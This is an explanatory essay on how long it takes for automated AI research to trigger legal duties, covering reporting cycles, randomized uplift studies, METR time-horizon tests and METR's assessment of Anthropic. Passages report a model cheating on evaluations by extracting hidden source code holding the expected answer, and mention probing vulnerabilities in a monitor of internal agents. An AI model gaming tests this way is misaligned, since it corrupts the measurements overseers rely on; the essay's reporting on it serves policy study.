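# The lag between AI research automation and its legal recognition

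## Where time passes between automated research and a legal duty

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. A government that wants to attach legal duties to this practice, such as letting outside auditors in, has to define how much automation triggers them. Automation continues during the time it takes to discover that a company has reached that threshold and to complete the steps that usually follow: a report, an official review, perhaps a lawsuit, and a period in which the company prepares to comply.

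The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI systems, published an introduction to automated AI research and development (R&D) on 30 November 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* defines "AI R&D automation", or research automation for short, as the growing delegation of research work to AI. Agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

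AISI describes a possible feedback loop in which improving AI systems can take over more of the research, and the research in turn produces better systems. Full automation, with no human needed anywhere in the process, is often called recursive self-improvement. AISI says it is uncertain how far and how fast this will go, and sees reasons for progress to slow as well as to speed up. But it warns that speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards, which would be a problem for any law that applies only after a measurement has been made.

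### Capability, share and pace

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, held in July 2025. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have built alone. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model practises and receives a score.

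A test can show whether an AI system is capable of writing a working training environment. The share of a company's training environments that came from AI is a separate measure, and so is pace, meaning whether those environments make the next model arrive sooner. They may not, if the environments are poor or the company lacks the computing power to train on them.

People often confuse these. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It treats test results as leading indicators of what companies could automate, because the frictions of real work make it unclear how directly benchmark scores translate into productivity. The tests also cover mainly software engineering and omit much other research work, such as deciding which ideas deserve attention. OpenAI reported a capability in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) when it announced an automated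 "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many bottlenecks.

Individual work can speed up far more than a company's overall progress. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's research from the inside in the autumn of 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that they were working about 12 times as fast as before, while most of the METR team judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

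Both figures could still be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the arithmetic; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before and capability nevertheless advances twice as fast, the methods must be improving at perhaps two to three times their old rate. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, which gives the two equal weight,

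rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With experiment compute held fixed, doubling or tripling the rate takes four to nine times the effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. The result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute have equal weight. If labour has an exponent of one third instead of one half, the same improvement takes 8 to 27 times the labour.

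A legislator has to choose which of these quantities to use as a trigger, the condition that brings a legal duty into effect, such as a measured share of automated work. A trigger based on capability may take effect long before one based on pace, even in the same company with the same models. Laws already enacted mostly use other measures, such as the computing power spent on training, and Toner and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the early transparency laws do not focus on indicators of automation. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the companies that publish metrics of automation and oversight have not proposed values at which those metrics would trigger limits.

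### One company, 339 days

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper, recommends placing auditors inside frontier AI companies. Suppose a legislature adopts this idea and requires such auditors at any developer whose AI systems do at least half of its research work. The developer must measure that share on the last day of each quarter and report it. The durations that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

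On 20 February the developer gives its staff a new internal model, and the AI share of the work reaches half. Nobody outside the company can see this. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for research before releasing them, so the public record may still end with the previous generation.

The quarter closes 39 days later, on 31 March. Staff then need 20 days to work out the share. They have to sample tasks and settle questions such as how to count a job in which a person wrote the plan and an AI system wrote the code. The turnaround of a test, study or assessment, meaning the time from its start to a result that others can use, depends heavily on the method. Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys, researcher headcounts and the division of computing power fairly straightforward to track. They expect significantly more effort for an uplift study, an experiment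 that compares people working with and without AI to measure how much AI helps them. A headcount is quick to produce, but it does not measure the share of work.

Executives and lawyers spend another 10 days on the report, and it reaches the authority on 30 April. The review lasts 90 days. An authority could have good reason to go slowly. METR (2026), for example, published a review on 8 May of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research. It objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey, and found that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from elsewhere.

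On 29 July the imagined authority issues a designation, an official decision that a particular company or model falls under a set of duties. The company sues and obtains a suspension, a court or agency order that excuses it from the duty while the challenge is pending. After 120 days the court rules for the authority. The statute then allows 60 days to prepare, so the duty becomes binding on 25 January, 339 days after the share reached half.

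Those 339 days are the recognition lag: the time from the moment a developer in fact meets the trigger condition to the moment the duty binds it. Where the stages run one after another, the lag is their sum:

L = W + M + F + R + S + C

Here W is the wait for the next reading, M the measurement's turnaround time, F the time to file the report, R the review, S the suspension and C the compliance period. In the example, 339 = 39 + 20 + 10 + 90 + 120 + 60.

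Some of these stages can overlap, which makes the total lag shorter than their sum. A developer that logs the work of its AI systems continuously can do most of the counting before the quarter ends, which brings M close to zero. Officials with standing access to the figures can start their review before the report arrives. The largest reduction in the example comes from the court stage. If the judge refuses a suspension, the company has to prepare while it litigates, so S becomes zero and the lag falls to 219 days. If the judge grants one but lets the compliance clock keep running, the two periods together take 120 days instead of 180.

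Other stages have a fixed order. An authority can review a figure only after someone has produced it, and a company can contest a designation only once it exists. The company may be able to challenge the statute itself years earlier, however, and a lawsuit that ends before the crossing adds nothing to the lag.

### What the reporting calendar costs

The statute's calendar sets the wait W for the next report, so more staff or better tools do not shorten it. A developer must report once every reporting cycle, a fixed interval of length T, such as three months. If the crossing is equally likely to fall on any day of the cycle, W ranges from zero to T and averages T/2. Quarterly reports therefore add about six weeks on average and three months at most, while annual reports add six months on average and a year at most.

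The "any day" assumption can understate the lag, because a developer that decides when to give its staff a new model can do so the day after a reading and have a full cycle before the next one.

The arithmetic also assumes that the report gives a snapshot of the share. It might instead give the average over the whole cycle, a natural choice for a noisy quantity. While the share climbs steadily, that average trails the current value by half a cycle, so the expected wait doubles to T and the worst case becomes one and a half cycles. A reading that wrongly puts the developer below the trigger adds a full cycle. If each reading has only an even chance of catching the crossing, the expected delay from misses is one further cycle. Such odds are plausible near the threshold, where a small error changes the answer.

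### Duties with and without an official decision

Most of the total delay disappears if the duty is self-executing, meaning it applies as soon as its condition is met, without an official decision. Speed limits work this way, because no officer has to designate a driver before the limit applies. In the imagined case, the auditors would be due on 20 February itself, or on 21 April if the 60 days of preparation still applied.

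On 20 February, however, the developer does not know it has crossed the threshold. Its staff finish counting on 20 April, and the authority learns of it ten days later, so a duty may bind the company before anyone is aware of it. A legislature could avoid this by starting the duty when the developer files a report showing a share of half or more. The duty would then bind 69 days after the crossing, or 129 days with the compliance period, without waiting for the review and the designation.

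Designation is slower, but someone other than the company decides. Anthropic's safety policy shows why that can matter. The policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress. By Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra compared the policy with METR's findings and concluded that the company had already crossed it. Under a self-executing duty with the same wording, Anthropic would have been the first to judge whether the duty applied.

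The same episode gives a rough idea of how long outside recognition takes when everybody cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. Its access to internal data ran from 12 August to 29 October, by Brinsa's account, and it published the review on 5 November. The public assessment therefore came 113 days after the date it concerned, even though no authority, designation or lawsuit was involved. Readers could not check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in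 October 2026* (2026).

### How far automation could get in the meantime

The harm from a lag depends on the overshoot, which is how far automation has moved past the trigger by the time the duty binds. If the share of automated work rises at a steady rate v, the overshoot is v × L, where L is the lag. Anthropic reported a rise from 1% to 26% over the five months to August 2026, an average of five percentage points a month. At that rate, the imagined developer, at half on 20 February, would reach full automation around 20 December, more than a month before the auditors arrive. A steady rate is a crude assumption, because the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over, or the feedback loop may speed up the rise.

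Chan and colleagues note that institutions may not speed up alongside AI. A quarter lasts three months however fast research moves, and a court that needs four months to hear a case still needs four months. They also warn that rapid progress could push officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. But they allow that visible acceleration might spur policymakers to act, and that better forecasting tools could help institutions adapt.

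In the invented case, automation passes well beyond the trigger before any duty applies, but only because of the numbers chosen for v and L. The length of the legal stages can be studied, since regulators and courts leave dated records. The speed of automation is harder to estimate. At the 2025 workshop, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data alone would lead the two groups to agree, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

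## Randomized studies of how much AI speeds up its users

A company's ordinary records cannot easily show that AI makes people work faster. Even if the heaviest AI users finish the most work, they may have been faster to begin with, or they may use AI mainly for the jobs it does well.

A randomized uplift study deals with both problems by randomly deciding who may use AI, either for each task or for each person. Quick workers and easy tasks are equally likely to end up in either group, so with enough assignments the groups differ only in their access to AI. If one group then finishes sooner by more than chance would explain, AI is the cause. Epoch AI, a research group, had no unassisted engineers for comparison when it estimated how much time AI saved on software work. Instead, it had language models estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and it said the results fell short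 of causal evidence.

### METR's first study

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first study of this kind. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve). Each programmer listed jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. Afterwards, the programmers reported how long each job had taken, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

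The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% means the work takes half as long. The programmers had to describe each task before the coin flip, because AI can change how people split up or pad their work. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or code submissions, and AI can increase both even when programmers don't get more done.

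Between February and June 2025 the programmers worked on 246 tasks of about two hours each. The AI models they used were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The gap of about 40 percentage points between that belief and the measured result is the main reason to want a randomized study as well as staff surveys.

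The slowdown was measured in a narrow setting. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They also warned that later models might well speed up the same programmers.

METR's *Investigación*, a dated list of its research, gives the study's publication date as 10 July 2025. The study therefore came out at most six weeks after data collection ended, which is fast for a study of this kind. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May, before data collection ended, and OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after publication.

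### The second study, and why METR distrusted it

METR began another study in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the outcome on 24 February 2026. Ten programmers from the first study and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects.

The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This means they worked about 1.2 times as fast, though the data fit anything from 1.6 times as fast to slightly slower. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

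METR (2026) thought the true effect was probably larger, and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A growing share of programmers would not agree to do half their work without AI, so the study missed the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people, but it thought high expectations of AI were the main reason programmers refused.

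Those who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

In an invented example, a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six jobs and eight hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the programmer keeps those four jobs out of the study, the researchers measure a drop from 60 hours to 54 and report a saving of 10%. The actual distortion may be smaller, since METR believed that the selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks.

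Random assignment also led to missing data, because some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time for unassisted work came out too low, which again makes the time saved by AI look smaller than it was.

Even the finished tasks were hard to time. Suppose someone spends 10 minutes instructing an AI agent, works on something else for an hour while it runs, and then checks the result for 15 minutes. The task has taken 25 minutes of attention and 85 minutes by the clock. Participants who worked this way told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of a different quality with AI, such as more tests or documentation, so tasks done with and without AI did not always involve the same work.

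Most of these problems push the estimate down, and METR regarded it as a likely lower bound. The problems also get worse as AI improves, because the more a tool helps, the fewer people will give it up for a study, and the more of the researchers' time each unassisted task takes. By late 2025, many of the most interesting tasks were never randomized, though randomization still worked as intended for the tasks that were.

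### A biology trial with tighter control

A laboratory trial from the same period avoided much of this, though it had drawbacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomized people instead of tasks. Of 153 participants, 77 could use leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. The researchers set the tasks, so participants could not hold back any that looked tedious, and blocked AI models on the second group's laptops and network.

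The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that was not significant. With only nine successes, however, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, which fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

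Hong and colleagues published their trial on 18 February 2026, 180 days after its last session. The trial studied biology beginners, so its result does not bear directly on AI research, but it is a useful guide to how long such trials take to report. The laboratory work took only eight of the 34 weeks between the first session and publication. Even if all the sessions had been held in one day, that period would have been just a quarter or so shorter.

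Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, defended such studies in a note for METR (2026). The trial's result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. It also settled an argument about how well beginners do without AI, and that baseline will remain useful after the models tested are out of date. But his first lesson was that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules. GovAI's summary of the note, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, recommends a pipeline of trials, ideally one every six months, and names skilled staff, more than money, as the main bottleneck.

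### Faster designs

One of the six ways forward METR listed in its February 2026 post was to give everyone the same task, and it has since tried a version of this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model.) They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

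The design removes several of the earlier problems, since participants neither have to work without AI nor choose the task. It also tests AI research itself, which the two earlier METR studies did not. If the participants work in parallel, a team could in principle collect its data within a week or two instead of five months. However, results from one task with an easily measured goal may generalize poorly to the rest of research. METR also calls its notes unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

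The pilot appeared nine months after METR announced that it was changing its methods, and by then Fable 5 was no longer new. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reviewed Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, was writing about its successor by 16 November. The other studies fell behind in much the same way:

| Study | Data collected | Published | AI systems tested | Newer systems by publication |
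|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first study | February–June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
| Biology trial | 26 June–22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | Leading models of mid-2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| METR's second study | From August 2025 | 24 February 2026 | Tools of late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Fixed-task pilot | 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 |

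The second METR study began in the month that OpenAI released GPT-5, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November. An average over the study's tasks therefore does not describe any particular model.

METR also proposes shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay, which would cut the months of data collection and might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Data collection takes up most of a study like METR's first, where it lasted about five months and the write-up took a few weeks. Shorter experiments would have saved much less time in the biology trial. Another proposal, randomizing people instead of tasks, would stop participants from picking tasks. But it probably wouldn't save time, because METR expects it to make recruitment harder and to require more data for the same precision.

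Questionnaires are quicker than randomized studies. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results on 11 May, though it warned that survey answers may not match reality. Another of the six options is to test AI systems working alone, which requires no human participants once the tasks exist.

The largest saving would come from data that already exist. METR's *Notas de investigación*, its list of shorter notes, includes an attempt by Amy Deng to put an upper limit on productivity gains from 5,305 records of METR staff at work with Claude Code. Kwa (2026), also at METR, needed little more than one published number. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI has sped up nothing else, a standard economic formula puts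 the gain in their total output at

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

Anyone can repeat this estimate as soon as a new figure comes out. But the figure counts lines of code, and AI tends to write more lines for the same job. Kwa corrected for this using METR's first randomized study, in which programmers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the formula then gives about 2.1. The estimate therefore still depended on a slower study of models more than a year older.

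For a law, the best arrangement may be a fixed-task study that a permanent team keeps ready to run. If the authority relies on a trial every six months and each trial takes five months, as METR's first did, it learns of a threshold crossing eight months late on average, after waiting three months for the next trial to start and five for the result. If each trial took two months, the average delay would fall to five. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, which used no randomization, took 11 weeks, so two months is ambitious but not absurd.

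### What a trigger based on such a study would detect

If a statute imposed a duty once AI made a company's researchers twice as fast, the legislature would have to specify which tasks count. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of tasks greatly changes the calculated speedup. An engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and pieces of code, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a piece of code to one hour but doesn't speed up documents.

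Without AI, an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly produces 4 documents and 0.8 pieces of code. With AI, the same output takes 4.8 hours, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast. But someone with AI would write more code. If the day is still split evenly, the output is 4 documents and 4 pieces of code, which would take 24 hours by hand, so by this measure the engineer is 3 times as fast. The gain in value lies between these two figures, and is a factor of 2.24 if value is the square root of documents times code. The company would be below the threshold by the first measure and above it by the other two. METR thinks that its two studies probably used a mixture of old and new kinds of task.

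The statute would also have to specify how sure the authority must be. A court might insist that the whole confidence interval lie above a twofold speed-up. For the returning programmers in METR's second study, each end of the interval differed from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.33, so the central estimate would have to reach about 2.65 for the lower end to exceed two. The larger group of new recruits gave a narrower interval, so 2.26 would be enough. If the speed-up doubled every year (an invented rate), this requirement would add about five months to the lag for the first group and two for the second, on top of the turnaround. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as much data, and METR's first study already used nearly 500 hours of programmers' time.

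A legislature could use the central estimate alone to decide which companies have the duty. This is quicker, but by chance some companies actually below the threshold would have the duty and some above it would not.

Within these limits, a randomized study can detect a large speed-up on defined tasks among people willing to take part. It is poorly suited to the later stages of automation, when an unassisted comparison becomes impractical because nobody will spend weeks doing by hand what an AI agent finishes overnight. METR's pilot avoids this problem by comparing two AI systems, but a speed-up of 1.8 over Opus 4.6 does not show the speed-up over no AI at all. A statute that adopted this design would have to name a reference model and ensure that it stayed available.

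A randomized study of a company's AI users also would not show whether the company as a whole was advancing faster. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more work back for changes. METR's first study counted only the hours of the person who wrote the code, so its result would not have included extra hours for the reviewer.

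The selection effects would be a bigger problem in a legal setting than they were for METR, because they make AI look less useful than it is and a company close to the threshold would have little reason to correct them. An authority could draw the tasks at random from the company's project records, so that staff could not hold any back. It would still depend on the staff to do their best on the tasks they had to do without AI.

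## Capability tests and outside assessments

In a capability test, the AI system works alone on a task, such as training an image classifier, and a program scores the result. The tests most relevant to research automation cover research engineering, which includes training models, debugging code and speeding up experiments. A tester with access to a new model can often get a result within weeks.

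### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can keep working.

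METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some come from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. Contractors attempt most tasks under much the same conditions as the AI, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Training a classifier, for example, takes about 45 minutes. Training an image model that resists adversarial inputs takes about four hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

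METR then runs the model on every task and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the method as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. In symbols,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only four hours at 80%.

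GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely hand over the first group if it knew which tasks were in it. The contractors whose times METR uses to measure task length are new to each task, so METR thinks they take longer than an expert who knew the project would. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore covers less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

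METR estimates that running the test takes one to two weeks or more, which is quick by legal standards. Its staff connect the model to its tools, adjust the setup on a small practice set, and run each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could finish in a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to look for runs in which the model cheated.

Publication can take much longer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR posted the model's time horizon on 3 February 2026. METR has limited staff and skips some models. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A law that relied on this measure would have to provide funding to test every model that might matter.

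### When the tasks run out

The method works only if the suite contains tasks the model fails. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI explained that the model had failed so few of them that METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

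METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder, METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. When METR added the result to its page on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR (2026) had introduced the suite barely three months earlier, on 29 January, as a larger replacement for the original. It had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. Even so, a legislature that set a trigger in hours would need a rule for handling changes to the tasks.

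In June, cheating complicated METR's (2026) pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. If a legal duty depended on this measure, the way evaluators treated runs with cheating could decide whether a company had that duty.

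*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder tasks on 20 November 2026, 196 days after the warning. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main result from The Information: models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected models to reach tasks of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a one-in-five chance that they would exceed about 40 hours.

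At that rate of doubling, the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 during the 196 days:

2^(6.4 months ÷ 3.6 months) ≈ 3.4.

By the same arithmetic, a test suite lasts 3.6 × log₂ k months if the longest horizon it can measure reliably is k times the current best. A suite with room for an eightfold increase would last about 11 months. Its replacement could easily take that long to build, because people have to do the tasks first. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of expert time, not counting failed attempts. Cotra notes that METR already relied more on guesses for its long tasks. An authority would probably have to commission the next suite as soon as it started using the current one. METR's plans in November 2025, a year before the new tasks appeared, included tools for measuring capabilities as they advance (METR, 2025).

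Some of the added tasks cover what the older ones left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, describes two that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction also takes judgment, so a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence that AI could run a research programme. Tasks that require judgment take longer to score, however, because someone has to read the answers.

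The wide intervals would also delay a legal finding. If a statute set the trigger at 16 hours and a court required the whole interval to lie above it, an interval shaped like the one for Mythos Preview would need a central estimate of about 30 hours. At the November rate of doubling, going from 16 to 30 hours would take another 3.3 months. For Opus 4.6, whose interval was wider relative to its estimate, the delay would be 4.2 months.

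Capability tests have been most useful for showing that AI research has not been automated. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly because of Opus 4.6's results on METR's own tests. A model that keeps failing research-engineering tasks is unlikely to be doing most of a company's research engineering. Once models pass nearly all the tasks, the tests can no longer support that inference. Benzinga (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its own assessment of research acceleration because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate.

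### Two weeks before release

Outside testers often work under a deadline that the developer sets. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. One was a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, on a limited budget. METR published its summary on 22 September, after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

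METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least about two weeks, so testers who have only that long have little time to repair a broken task or learn how to get the best from an unfamiliar model. An inspection of a company's internal systems can be nearly as quick. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to its account of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The exercise was about security and did not measure how much research the agents were doing.

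The larger delay comes before the tests begin, because a model affects research from the day staff start using it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts code written per employee and marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release.

Suppose, with invented dates, that a company gives its staff a new model on 2 March and releases it on 1 June. If outside testers examine the model during the two weeks before release, their results come out 91 days after staff began using it. Had the same two-week test started on 2 March, the results would have been ready by 16 March. The test adds two weeks to the recognition lag in both cases, and waiting for the release adds another 11. If the company never releases the model, a rule that ties testing to release requires no test.

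By June, the staff in this example may also be using the next model. The authority would then receive a careful report on a system the company no longer uses for its most advanced work.

Earlier testing has drawbacks. A model may change after its first internal use and then need a second test, and METR says that non-public models need extra access controls and debugging. METR also publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so an early test would shorten the lag only if the authority received the result privately. The authority would then know about the model's abilities but would still have to ask how the company was using it.

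For Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. Ten days of capability testing can help answer the first question, but METR needed records from inside the company to answer the second.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR was already collecting such records for its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the result on 5 November, 85 days after the work began. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or about 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

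Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR also saw forecasts for a future model and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

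These terms differed from a permanent presence in the company. Two months after the assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

One of the most useful items was the date on which each model became available to most employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times.

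The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two slopes:

acceleration = (rise in score per month since October 2025) ÷ (rise per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

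METR also weighed evidence that it could not publish. It estimated overall that the pace on well-specified tasks had probably doubled. The team was not unanimous, and its members would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica reports that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers at the company described early signs that this might change.

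How much of the acceleration came from AI is less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. A randomized study could measure AI's effect on a particular task, but METR had no comparable company without AI to compare with Anthropic, so the 80% figure is a judgment by people who had seen the data.

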